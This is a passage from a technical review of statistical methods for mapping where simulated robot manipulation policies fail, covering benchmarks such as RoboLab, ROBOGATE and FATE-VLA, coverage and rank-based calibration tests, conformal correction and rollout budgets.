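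The location of the peak is less certain, because the rollouts probably clustered near it. RoboLab's scene generator puts the centre of the table 0.55 metres from the robot, so the usual object position is probably close to half a metre away. If the three object tests had equal numbers of rollouts, the density of rollouts along the line from the robot was 5.5 times as high at the usual position as it was 25 centimetres nearer or further. Without a correction, even a policy that succeeded equally often everywhere would show a peak at the usual position. The weights should again remove this false peak, but they depend on the few rollouts at the edges.

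Reach is also just one possible reason for the drop. An object in an unusual place looks different in the camera images and may be rare in the training data, and a posterior over distance can't separate these causes.

### Conditioning on success

Conditioning on success makes sense for a policy as weak as π0. It failed in 90% of the wrist-camera rollouts, so by Bayes' rule its failure distribution can't exceed the operating distribution by more than a factor of 1/0.9, or 1.11, at any displacement, and a plot of its failures would be nearly flat. A plot of failures would show more for π0.5 when objects move up to 20 centimetres, because it fails in only 5% of those rollouts. However, 40 rollouts contain just two failures.

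The trained network already contains a density for failure as well. Publishing both densities and the success rate would let a reader recover the failure map.

Yang and colleagues report no coverage test. They didn't hold back rollouts to check the posteriors, or train several networks to see how much the curves change, so the posteriors have no error bars. With so few rollouts, a logistic regression of success on the two camera displacements would have been a better choice and would have given standard errors. Even then, the results would cover only two easy tasks, and π0.5 fails in most rollouts on the full benchmark, where other conditions may matter more.

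### ROBOGATE's boundary

Kim used 30,000 rollouts to map where a pick-and-place controller changes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 rollouts on a Franka arm and 10,000 on a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. Kim chose the conditions by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are rollouts and samples each slice once.

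For the second stage, Kim split the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept the bins in which 30% to 70% of the first-stage rollouts succeeded. The kept ranges form a box, and the Franka arm ran another 10,000 rollouts inside it. Kim reserved 30% of these for slippery, heavy objects, with friction below 0.3 and a mass of at least half a kilogram. Kim then fitted a logistic regression to all 20,000 Franka rollouts to estimate the failure map.

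Timeouts are the most common failure at most friction values below about 0.77, probably because the gripper keeps slipping, and collisions are the most common above that value. The overall failure probability does not show this change.

Adding the second stage raised the model's ranking score, the share of failure–success pairs it orders correctly, from 75.4% to 78.0%. This is weak evidence for targeted sampling. The paper gives 75.4% both for the first 10,000 Franka rollouts and for a comparison study with 20,000 uniform ones, so it's unclear whether Kim ran the larger study. Kim also calls it an improvement that 31.1% of the second-stage rollouts fell in the zone with 30% to 70% success, but expected about 40% from uniform sampling in the same box. The ranking score also doesn't measure calibration, because halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged.

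Kim turns the results into operating limits, such as a minimum friction of 0.49. The controller fails half the time at that friction, so an object just above the limit would still be a poor choice for a factory. The 95% interval for this threshold, from 0.450 to 0.545, accounts for the number of rollouts but not for errors in the simulator or for the ranges chosen for the other seven parameters, which the threshold averages over. Kim also says that a 1-kilogram object needs a friction of 0.62, but the paper's boundary formula gives 0.82.

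The published data format includes an "analytical failure probability" for each rollout, but Kim doesn't explain in the paper how it was calculated. Kim works for AgentAI, the company behind ROBOGATE, and concludes that robot policies need a validation step of this kind. Independent replication would make the results more convincing.

### Learned policies that never succeed

The boundary is for a scripted controller. Kim also tested seven VLA models on 68 fixed scenarios, counting the original and fine-tuned versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 separately, and every model failed all 68. A model's true success rate on such scenarios could still be as high as 4%, but these results give no boundary to map. The estimated failure map is 1 everywhere, so the estimated failure distribution is the same as the operating distribution.

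An engineer can't use the scripted controller's boundary either. That controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios but in only 33.3% of the first-stage Franka rollouts, so the scenarios must be much easier than the conditions Kim mapped.

A failure margin, such as the smallest distance between the gripper and the object, could have recovered some information by showing which scenarios came closest to a grasp. The failure types do differ between models. SmolVLA, a small model from Hugging Face, collided with something in 66 scenarios, while the other six models mostly closed the gripper without touching the object.

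### A gap of 97.65 points

Kim's central result is that the fine-tuned GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios, which run in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Kim describes the difference as a gap between simulators and says that the environment, camera, language and initial conditions were the same in both tests.

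The paper's own discussion contradicts this by listing different object meshes, materials, workspace layouts and camera placements among the reasons for the gap. The model had also trained on LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, so its high score was on familiar scenes. Kim notes that on another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero after changes to the objects, instructions and starting states within the same simulator. Changing the scenes can therefore cause a drop this large without a change of simulator.

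The model may also have failed because of how it was connected to the simulator. The fine-tuned model expects images from a front camera and a wrist camera, but the paper describes a single screen-capture camera in ROBOGATE. The software also converts the model's outputs into arm movements using fixed scales of 0.02 metres and 0.05 radians. If the model ran without a wrist image, or if these scales differed from those in its training data, it could miss every object. The scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, which Kim takes to rule out a software fault, but that controller doesn't need camera images or the conversion of a neural network's outputs, so its success doesn't test those parts.

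Some VLA models can complete tasks in Isaac Sim. In RoboLab, which also runs in Isaac Sim, a version of GR00T N1.6 fine-tuned on real recordings succeeded in 7.2% of rollouts and π0.5 in 28%. To isolate the effect of the simulator, an engineer would need to rebuild the LIBERO scenes in Isaac Sim with the same objects, cameras, instructions and starting positions. The engineer could then test the physics without images by replaying the arm movements from successful MuJoCo rollouts, and test the images by changing only the renderer.

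### Searching for failures with a random forest

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned policies that sometimes succeed. The task was to pick up one of seven objects in SimplerEnv, a widely used simulation environment, and the parameters were the object's type, position and orientation. Each search ran 200 scenes, starting with scenes as different as possible from those already tested. Once the rollouts included both a success and a failure, the search trained a classifier to predict failure and retrained it after every rollout.

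Most of the best results came from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One version ranks each candidate scene by

α × (predicted failure probability) + (1 − α) × (distance from tested scenes),

where α rises from near zero to 0.85 during the search. Kanwal and colleagues repeated each search ten times:

| Policy | Failures in random scenes | Failures in the best guided search |
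|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |

Spreading the scenes out without a classifier barely improved on random testing, so the classifier produced nearly all of the gain. This is good evidence that failures depend on the object and its position in a way that a simple model can learn from 200 rollouts.

The higher percentages are hit rates, meaning the share of scenes chosen by the guided search in which the policy failed. Kanwal and colleagues write that the success rate of GR00T N1.6 dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%, but only the choice of scenes changed. The random tests are the better guide to its failure rate. They used 2,000 scenes per policy, and GR00T failed in about 710 of them, a rate of 35.6% with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. When failures are this common, random sampling already describes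 the failure distribution well, and the search adds little. For GR00T, the search raised the number of failures per run from about 71 to 131, but the share of the workspace covered by failing rollouts rose only from 78% to 83%.

Importance weights can't correct the guided samples, because the search always runs the best-scoring candidate and has no known proposal density. But the random forest itself estimates the failure map, so an engineer could average its predictions over uniformly drawn scenes and compare the result with the 35.6% from random testing. The four measures Kanwal and colleagues use cover the number and variety of failures but don't test whether the forest's probabilities are right.

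Several of these studies report very different results for models with the same name. GR00T N1.6 failed in 36% of the random SimplerEnv scenes, 93% of RoboLab's rollouts and all of ROBOGATE's. The versions, tasks and cameras differed, so a failure map for GR00T N1.6 is of little use without the exact version and set-up.

### A risk score with a known proposal

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, also train a classifier on rollout outcomes, but they use it to collect training data for a second policy that specialises in difficult conditions. Their tests include simulated arms, a four-legged robot and a physical arm. Instead of always running the riskiest candidate, they draw from a list of candidates S with probability

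q(s) = (1 − ε) κ(s) / Σκ + ε / |S|,

where κ rises with the risk score and ε keeps every candidate possible. In one manipulation test, the candidates are 1,331 forces that might push the arm, and κ is exp(3C) for a risk score C between 0 and 1. The riskiest force can therefore get at most about 20 times as much weight as the safest.

Because q is known, He and colleagues can reweight the results to match the original distribution. The weights are harder to control when the force changes at every step, since the weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its steps. Fifty steps with a weight of 1.1 each give the rollout a weight of about 117.

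He and colleagues state that the risk score is a ranking and not a calibrated probability. One reason is class rebalancing, which makes rare failures count for more during training. If each failure counts k times as much as a success, a perfectly trained classifier returns

s(θ) = k c(θ) / (k c(θ) + 1 − c(θ))

instead of the true failure probability c(θ).

In the friction example, giving failures and successes equal total weight requires k = 8.26. The score is then 0.99 for slippery objects, where the true probability is 0.9, and 0.14 for ordinary ones, where it is 0.02. The scores rank the two kinds of object correctly, but reading them as probabilities would give a failure rate of 23% instead of 10.8%, and would attribute 43% of failures to slippery objects instead of 83%. If k is known, c = s / (s + k(1 − s)) recovers the true probability c from the score s. He and colleagues also label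 the last steps before a fall as failures, and there is no similarly simple correction for that change.

In the reported experiments, the combined policies reduced failure rates by 59% to 67% for locomotion and manipulation, and by 8% to 25% on VLA benchmarks. A score can therefore be good enough to guide training but not to estimate a failure distribution. The combined policies keep the original policy for ordinary conditions because training on difficult cases can weaken it there. In a small classification test, training on more of the difficult regions raised accuracy from 45% to 77% on difficult regions missing from the other training set, but lowered it from 92% to 71% on ordinary examples.

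### A brute-force failure map

When there are few parameters and the simulator is fast, an engineer can measure the failure map directly. *Mulligan* (2026) includes such a map for a learned policy on a simulated task called Square-Narrow. The map covers 80 starting states, combining two positions along one axis, five along the other and eight rotations of the object. The policy ran 50 times from each state, for 4,000 rollouts in total.

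The policy succeeded in 86% of rollouts. Its success rate was at or near 100% in most of the 80 states, but it failed most of the time in a small group of position and rotation combinations. If the policy failed every time in about 11 states, or three quarters of the time in about 15, those states would account for the entire 14% failure rate.

Repeated rollouts from each starting state show that much of the variation comes from the starting conditions rather than the policy's own randomness. A single rollout from each state would produce about 11 failures but couldn't show which of them would happen again. Even with 50 rollouts per state, the estimated failure rate has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a state where the policy fails half the time, and a state with no observed failures could have a true failure rate of up to 6%.

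The policy learned from 300 rollouts whose starting states were spread evenly over the full range, so the pattern doesn't come from gaps in the training data. Some combinations seem to be harder for this policy even with similar amounts of data. The grid is too coarse to show where the difficult regions begin, especially along the axis with only two positions. But with three parameters and about 560 failures, it could serve as a reference for testing a neural posterior, much as brute-force sampling did for DiFS.

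## Coverage tests and the number of rollouts

Few policies have a brute-force failure map to compare against, so an engineer usually has to check an estimated failure distribution another way. The coverage test from the first section needs only fresh rollouts from the same simulator.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, define the expected coverage of an estimated posterior at level 1 − α as

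C(1 − α) = E[ 1{θ ∈ R(x)} ].

Here R(x) is the smallest region that contains a fraction 1 − α of the estimated posterior probability for outcome x. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the true setting lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The average is over settings drawn from the prior and outcomes simulated from those settings.

For the thrown ball, we would draw 1,000 angles, simulate a throw for each, compute a 90% region from each distance, and count how often the region contains the angle that produced the throw. A calibrated estimate would give a count near 900, with a standard error of about 9. A count of 700 means the estimate is overconfident, and a count of 980 means it is conservative.

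The smallest region of a neural density can have an awkward shape, but checking whether it contains the true setting doesn't require tracing its outline. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to draw many samples from the estimated posterior and evaluate its density at each one. The density that 10% of the samples fall below is the cutoff for the 90% region, so the true setting is inside if its density reaches that cutoff.

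### Simulation-based calibration

Coverage at 90% can be right while the rest of the distribution is wrong. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, test one parameter at a time across its whole distribution:

1. Draw a true setting from the prior.
2. Simulate an outcome at that setting.
3. Draw L samples, such as 99, from the estimated posterior for that outcome.
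4. Count how many of the samples lie below the true setting. This count is the rank, and it runs from 0 to L.
5. Repeat N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is correct, the true setting and the L samples all come from the same distribution given the outcome. The true setting is then equally likely to have any of the L + 1 ranks, so the histogram is flat.

The shape of an uneven histogram helps diagnose the error. If the posterior is too narrow, the true setting falls outside the samples too often and the histogram has a ∪ shape. A posterior that is too wide gives a ∩ shape. If the samples are too low on average, high ranks occur too often.

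Random variation makes every histogram uneven, so Talts and colleagues add a band that should contain 99% of the bars. They suggest about 20 repetitions per bar, or 200 for a ten-bar histogram. Small errors are easier to see in a plot of cumulative counts. In one of their tests, which used 1,000 repetitions on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, every bar stayed inside the band, but the cumulative plot showed a slight excess of low ranks.

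An uneven histogram can have causes other than a faulty posterior estimator. Talts and colleagues got a ∪ shape from an exact calculation by drawing the true values from a much wider prior than the one in the model. A robot engineer would see the same shape after training on one operating distribution and testing on a wider one. Samples from a Markov chain can also make the histogram uneven, because neighbouring samples resemble each other and tend to fall on the same side of the true value. The remedy is to keep only every tenth or hundredth sample, depending on how slowly the chain moves.

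### An estimate that learns nothing

The estimator from the first section that always returns the operating distribution passes both the coverage test and the rank test. The two tests share this weakness because expected coverage is a rank test applied to the estimated density instead of to a parameter. More generally, the rank test can only find errors that affect the quantities it ranks, which is the problem referred to in the subtitle of *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation: The Choice of Test Quantities Shapes Sensitivity* (2022).

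Laplante and colleagues propose a measure that does detect this error. For each outcome, let a be the true share of the posterior inside the stated region. Their measure is the average over outcomes of

a log(a / (1 − α)) + (1 − a) log((1 − a) / α).

This is the KL divergence between the true and stated shares. It is never negative, so opposite errors for failures and successes cannot cancel.

In the friction example, that estimator's 90% region contains 16.7% of failures and 98.9% of successes. The new measure is 1.49 for failures and 0.07 for successes. Its average is 0.22, whereas a correct estimate would score zero.

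Computing a requires many rollouts with the same outcome. These are easy to collect when there are only two outcomes, but a full trajectory never occurs twice. Laplante and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence from the true posterior to the estimate is an upper bound on their measure, and the ordinary NPE loss equals that divergence plus a constant. A practical test is therefore to compare the estimator's loss on held-back rollouts with the prior's loss. If the estimator's loss is no lower, it has learned nothing, even if its coverage is good.

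### Testing on failures alone

With a yes-or-no outcome, expected coverage splits into two parts. For the friction policy,

C = 0.108 × (coverage among failures) + 0.892 × (coverage among successes).

A coverage test can miss a serious error in the failure distribution because 89% of the test draws are successes. Suppose the stated 90% regions contain 90% of successes but only 80% of failures. Overall coverage is then 88.9%, a shortfall of 1.1 points. With 1,000 draws the standard error is 0.9 points, so the estimate would usually pass. Among the 108 failures in the same test, the shortfall is 10 points and the standard error is 2.9 points.

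*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about Bayesian inference in general. Once researchers have their data, whether the inference works for that data matters more than how well it performs on average over the whole prior. For a failure study, this means discarding the successful test rollouts.

The rank test also becomes stronger. All the failures share one estimated posterior, q(θ|F), so ranking each failure's friction value against samples from q compares two sets of friction values. If the ranks are uniform, the estimated distribution of friction among failures is correct, so an estimator that returns the operating distribution no longer passes.

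Suppose the estimate puts 70% of failures below 0.1 when the true share is 83%. In a histogram with ten bars and 108 failures, the first seven bars would average 13 failures and the last three would average 6, while a correct estimate would average 10.8 in every bar. Individual bars vary by about 3, so the pattern is easy to miss. The cumulative count shows it more clearly, because the first seven bars would hold 90 failures in total, three standard errors more than the 76 or so expected from a correct estimate.

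Testing parameters one at a time can miss errors in how they combine. For example, friction and mass, each scaled from 0 to 1, might both be below 0.5 in half the failures and both above 0.5 in the rest. An estimate that treats them as independent and uniform passes the rank test for each parameter. Ranking the difference between friction and mass reveals the error, because the two differ by 1/6 on average among the true failures and by 1/3 in the estimate. An engineer should therefore rank both the raw parameters and the quantities that will matter in use, such as the distance from a proposed operating limit.

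### The trust crisis study

Hermans and colleagues ran the largest of these coverage comparisons. They tested NPE and NRE, which train a single network for all possible observations, and five methods that estimate the posterior for one observation: rejection ABC, a staged form of ABC, and sequential versions of NPE, NRE and NLE. The seven benchmarks ranged from a toy problem to models of epidemics, queues, colliding black holes and streams of stars, with at most three unknown parameters each.

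The simulation budgets ran from 1,024 to 131,072. For NPE and NRE, the study trained five networks at each budget and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations, which gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points at the 90% level. The other methods need a new set of simulations and a new estimate for each observation, so the study repeated the whole procedure for 300 observations, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The common benchmarks took about 200 processor-days for NPE or NRE and 2,800 for each of the other methods.

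The study's plots compare stated coverage with actual coverage, so a calibrated method follows the diagonal. Every method fell below the diagonal on at least one problem, meaning it was overconfident. Overconfidence was usually worse with small simulation budgets and for methods that target a single observation to save simulations. It sometimes persisted even with the largest budgets.

Hermans and colleagues suggest that sequential methods can become more confident in a wrong estimate because later rounds don't simulate settings that an early round wrongly ruled out, so nothing corrects the mistake. For ABC, they suggest two causes, a loose tolerance and smoothing over a small number of accepted samples. A yes-or-no outcome removes the first cause because the tolerance is zero, but smoothing over 22 failures can still give a misleading density.

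They averaged five networks that had different random starting weights and the same training data, which raised coverage above that of the average single network in every comparison. Training each network on a random resample of the data, known as bagging, helped less reliably. Averages could still be overconfident. They also describe a simple correction after training, in which regions labelled 95% that contain 90% of the true settings are used as the 90% regions.

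The results are strong evidence that low coverage is common, since the study covers many methods and problems and the tests are large. They don't show how often coverage would be low for a failure distribution, because all seven benchmarks have detailed outcomes, whereas a failure study may have a single bit per rollout and far fewer than 1,024 useful examples.

Testing the coverage of a sequential method normally takes hundreds of repeat runs, because each test simulation produces a new observation and the method has to be retrained for it. This was an obstacle in the study, but it does not apply to robots when the observation is simply "the rollout failed". Every new failure then tests the same estimate, so the engineer needs no retraining, only enough plain rollouts to collect the failures.

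Hermans and colleagues argue that it is better for a posterior to be too wide than too narrow, because wrongly excluding a plausible value does more harm in science than failing to exclude an implausible one. This advice applies only partly to failure distributions, because an estimate that is conservative about where failures occur can understate the failure probability in the most dangerous condition. Suppose a wide estimate for the friction policy puts 60% of failures at friction below 0.1 instead of 83%. Converting it to a failure map gives a failure probability of 0.6 × 0.108 / 0.1 = 0.65 for slippery objects, when the true value is 0.9.

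### Remedies for small budgets

Laplante and colleagues change the training objective with a method called DRO-NPE. Ordinary NPE minimises the average loss over the simulated pairs, and with few pairs the network can fit chance features of them. DRO-NPE minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a set distance ε of the simulated pairs, where distance measures how far the pairs would have to move. A network that concentrates the posterior tightly around one simulated setting does badly when that setting moves slightly, so the method favours broader posteriors. At ε = 0 it is ordinary NPE. They report better coverage and calibration on standard benchmarks and also apply the method to a problem in cosmology. They argue that earlier methods that add a penalty for overconfidence have no guarantee on the size of the error and may produce posteriors too wide to be useful.

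Bayesian neural networks can be calibrated after about ten simulations, but they may have learned little by then. In the cosmology problem that Delaunoy and colleagues studied, the posteriors were both calibrated and informative after a few hundred simulations. A few hundred rollouts is realistic for a robot policy, but if only a tenth of them fail, the network has only a few dozen failures to learn from.

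The simplest remedy for poor calibration is still to run more simulations. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) compares networks trained on 3,000 and 30,000 simulations and reports better calibration with the larger set. Not all of the errors were overconfidence, since coverage for one parameter was mostly above the ideal.

*Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) also compares several networks, on the reasoning that stable training should give similar posteriors. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable. Five networks trained on the same 22 failures could all estimate the share of slippery failures at 91%, because 20 of the 22 happened to involve slippery objects. Bagging shows this sampling error better, although it improved coverage less in the Hermans study. It resamples the rollouts for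 each network, so the estimated share varies by roughly its true standard error, which is 8 points (next table).

Conformal correction adjusts the network's regions without retraining the network. *CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained posterior and held-out simulated pairs. It scores each pair, for example by the estimated density at the true setting, and moves the cutoff until the regions contain the required share of these settings. The resulting coverage guarantee holds no matter how poor the network is.

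The basic guarantee averages over all outcomes, so successes could again hide a problem with failures. Cabezas and colleagues also use a regression tree to divide the outcomes into groups, and correct each group separately. With a yes-or-no outcome, the groups are successes and failures. An engineer can set the cutoff from held-back failures alone, and the guarantee then applies to failures.

The correction needs at least 9 held-back failures for a 90% region, 19 for a 95% region, and 99 for a 99% region. With fewer, the only region that meets the guarantee is the entire parameter space. The friction policy would produce 9 failures in about 83 rollouts and 99 in about 920, but a policy that fails once in 1,000 tries would need 9,000 and 99,000 rollouts. Cabezas and colleagues mention holding back 20% of the training simulations. In a study with 200 rollouts of the friction policy, that would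 leave about four failures, fewer than even a 90% region needs.

The guarantee is also an average over repeated studies. With nine held-back failures, the nominal 90% region contains less than 80% of failures in 13% of studies. With 22, this happens in about 5% of studies. Conformal correction also can't make a bad estimate informative. If the network returns the uniform operating distribution, every setting has the same score, so the corrected region covers all of them.

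### What 200 rollouts can establish

The next table gives expected figures for the friction policy. The last column assumes that all the failures are new ones, kept out of training and used to test a 90% region. (Earlier tables gave 95% errors, which are about twice the standard errors shown here.)

| Rollouts | Failures | Standard error, failure rate of 10.8% | Standard error, 83% share below 0.1 | Standard error, coverage of a 90% region |
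|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.4 points | 16 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 22 | 2.2 points | 8 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,000 | 108 | 1.0 point | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 5,000 | 540 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

With 200 rollouts, an engineer can say that the policy fails in roughly 6% to 15% of conditions and that most failures involve slippery objects. A study of this size would contain on average only three or four failures with ordinary objects, and 12% of such studies would contain one or none. These are too few to show which ordinary objects the policy drops.

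A further 200 rollouts, used only for testing, would be too few to measure calibration well. Even if 20 of 22 new failures (91%) fell inside the stated 90% region, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the region contains at least 74% of failures. Measuring coverage to within 3 percentage points either way takes about 380 failures, or 3,600 rollouts of this policy.

Robot benchmarks often use far fewer rollouts per task. Yang and colleagues ran each RoboLab task 10 times per policy and give approximate 95% intervals for two budgets:

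| Episodes per task | True success rate near 50% | True success rate near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |

The ±19 figure comes from a formula that fails when there are few rollouts. Here it gives an upper limit of 109%, which is impossible for a success rate. For 9 successes in 10, the exact 95% interval runs from 56% to 99.7%.

Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task or for telling apart policies that differ by less than 10 points. One hundred episodes are enough for a rough success rate, but too few to tell such policies apart. If two policies both succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates has a 95% margin of error of 14 points after 100 episodes each. Success rates over all 120 tasks are much more precise. The best policy's 28% success rate comes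 from 1,200 rollouts and has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

### Bounds that hold for any policy

Standard errors are unreliable when failures are few, and a study with no failures has an estimated standard error of zero. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give upper bounds on the failure rate that hold at any sample size. The bounds don't depend on the robot, the number of parameters or the form of the policy. For yes-or-no outcomes, their bound matches a standard one due to Clopper and Pearson. With k failures in N rollouts, the upper bound p̄ is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ:

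Σ C(N, i) p̄ⁱ (1 − p̄)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts out of N. If k = 0, the formula reduces to p̄ = 1 − δ^(1/N). At 95% confidence, 200 rollouts without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1.5%, and 22 failures in 200 show that it is below about 15%.

The guarantee requires independent rollouts from a simulator that exactly matches the conditions of use. Vincent and colleagues also calculate how the guarantee weakens when the match is imperfect. It also needs a correction when an engineer tests several policies and keeps the best, because the best result may be due to luck. One correction is to divide δ by the number of policies. If ten policies were tested, 200 rollouts without a failure show only that the chosen policy's failure rate is below 2.6%.

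The same bound applies to one part of the failure map. In a typical study of 200 rollouts, 20 involve slippery objects and 18 of those fail. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the failure probability with slippery objects is 68% to 99%. If 4 of the other 180 rollouts fail, the interval for ordinary objects is 0.6% to 5.6%. These intervals are far apart, so 200 rollouts are enough to show which side of the 0.1 dividing line is dangerous, provided the engineer chose that line in advance.

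### When to stop testing a failure region

Deciding which settings lie in the failure region can take fewer rollouts than measuring how often the policy fails. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, give a rule for when to stop. They fit a Gaussian process to the results so far and apply it to a fixed list of candidate settings. For each setting, the fitted model gives three probabilities:

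- that the true value is above the threshold;
- that it is at or below the threshold;
- that it is outside a narrow band of width ε around the threshold.

The smallest of the three, r(θ), is the chance of misclassifying that setting when a setting inside the band may count as "too close to call". The next test takes place where r(θ) is largest. Testing stops when

1 − Σ r(θ) ≥ δ,

where the sum runs over all candidates and δ is the required confidence, such as 0.95. (The paper's abstract writes the confidence as 1 − δ, but its stopping rule uses δ.) The proof relies on a simple fact: the chance that at least one classification is wrong can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

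The band prevents a common waste of rollouts. Without it, a search that always tests the most uncertain setting will keep returning to one whose true value is almost exactly at the threshold, because no amount of testing settles which side it is on.

A rough version of the rule works for the friction example without a Gaussian process. The engineer divides friction into ten equal bins, sets the threshold at one half, and starts with a uniform prior on each bin's failure probability. After seven straight successes in a bin, the chance that its failure probability exceeds one half is 1 in 256. If every bin gives seven identical results, the chance of misclassifying at least one bin is about 4%, and the engineer can stop. A bin with one result that differs from the rest needs 11 rollouts instead of seven. Most studies of the friction policy would finish in fewer than 100 rollouts.

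Those 100 rollouts are enough because the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.02, are far from one half. If a bin's failure probability were exactly 0.5, it would take about 200 rollouts in that bin alone to show that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A long candidate list also makes the rule strict. With 1,000 settings and 95% confidence, the average chance of error per setting has to be below 1 in 20,000.

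Ishibashi and colleagues also use the result to derive a lower bound on the F-score, which combines the share of flagged settings that are in the region with the share of the region that the search flagged. If the search flags 10 settings and leaves 5 unclassified, the F-score is at least 20/25, or 0.8, with the stated confidence.

The guarantee depends on the Gaussian process, which assumes Gaussian measurement noise and so suits a failure margin better than a yes-or-no result. It also assumes that the fitted smoothness is right. If a policy fails only in a narrow strip of camera angles between two tested settings, the model may assign a high probability to the strip being safe, and the rule will then end testing too early.

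### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested how the coverage of a failure distribution for a learned robot policy changes with the number of rollouts. The closest is *Audit Before You Commit* (2026), in which a robot probes an object a limited number of times and then commits to one action. The study doesn't estimate where a policy fails, and its coverage concerns what the robot has inferred about the object. It measures that coverage, and the gap between predicted and actual failure, at several numbers of probes. The robot underestimated failure, and a margin tuned on validation data corrected this on average. A distribution-free margin, meant to cover 80% of objects even at the worst number of probes for each, came to 0.90 on a scale where certain failure is 1, which would make nearly every action look unsafe.

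The missing experiment would be affordable for a policy that fails fairly often, such as the one on the Square-Narrow task, which failed in 14% of rollouts:

1. Choose two to four environment parameters and an operating distribution. Run 10,000 plain rollouts and set the roughly 1,400 failures aside for testing.
2. Run 50 separate training sets of 1,000 rollouts each. Take the first 100, 200 and 500 rollouts of each set as the smaller budgets.
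3. At every budget, fit a logistic regression, a single NPE network, an average of five networks and a Bayesian neural network. Apply the conformal correction to each where there are enough failures.
4. Measure the coverage of the 50%, 90% and 99% regions on the test failures alone, along with the size of the regions and the loss relative to the operating distribution.
5. Report the average and the spread over the 50 training sets.

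The test failures would measure the coverage of a 90% region with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The 50 repeats matter because an engineer with one rollout budget gets only one estimate, and a method can have the right coverage on average even when half its estimates are far too narrow and half are far too wide. At 30 seconds per rollout, the 60,000 rollouts would take 500 hours on one simulator, or five hours on 100 running in parallel.

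A smaller pilot could reuse the 4,000 Square-Narrow rollouts. Half of the 50 rollouts from each starting state would form a pool for training sets of 100 to 1,000 rollouts. The other half would provide about 280 test failures, enough for a standard error of 1.8 points. Because the training sets would overlap and the grid has only 80 states, the pilot could show gross overconfidence when a method is trained on few rollouts, but not how well the method locates the edge of a failure region.

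## Experiments in which the simulator is known to be wrong

A coverage test can't reveal an error in the simulator, because the test's fresh rollouts come from that same simulator. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* that such tests check the inference procedure on the assumption that the simulator is correct.

### A boundary in the wrong place

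Suppose the real gripper is slightly weaker than the simulated one in the friction example. The real policy fails with probability 0.9 when friction is below 0.15, instead of below 0.1, and with probability 0.02 everywhere else. Its failure rate is

0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.135 + 0.017 = 0.152.

The simulator predicts a failure rate of 10.8%, with 83% of failures at frictions below 0.1. The real robot fails 15.2% of the time, and 59% of its failures (0.09/0.152) are in that range. Another 30% are at frictions between 0.1 and 0.15, compared with fewer than 1% in the simulator.

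More rollouts only make the wrong answer more precise:

| Simulated rollouts | 95% interval for the failure rate (really 15.2%) | 95% interval for the share below 0.1 (really 59%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% to 19% | 52% to 100% |
| 200 | 6.5% to 15.1% | 68% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% to 12.7% | 76% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 10.6% to 11.0% | 82.6% to 84.0% |

Only the smallest study has intervals wide enough to include the real values.

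In this simulator, an object with friction 0.08 behaves exactly like a real one with friction 0.12. Changing the friction setting removes the mismatch, so the simulator isn't misspecified in the usual sense. *Robust variational neural posterior estimation for simulation-based inference* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) uses a definition that suits failure studies better. Under that definition, a simulator is misspecified if, with the same prior, some observation leads to different posteriors depending on whether it comes from the simulator or the real world. "The robot failed" is such an observation here.

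### Networks and unfamiliar data

In most controlled studies of faulty simulators, researchers infer the simulator's settings from detailed data rather than inferring the conditions under which a policy fails. Cannon, Ward and Schmon ran the first such benchmark for neural methods in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (2022). They chose three models whose posteriors other methods can compute accurately, simulated 50 observations from each, and distorted every observation at four increasing strengths. They trained NPE, NLE and NRE on 1,000 to 100,000 undistorted simulations and measured how much of the reference posterior each method's credible regions contained.

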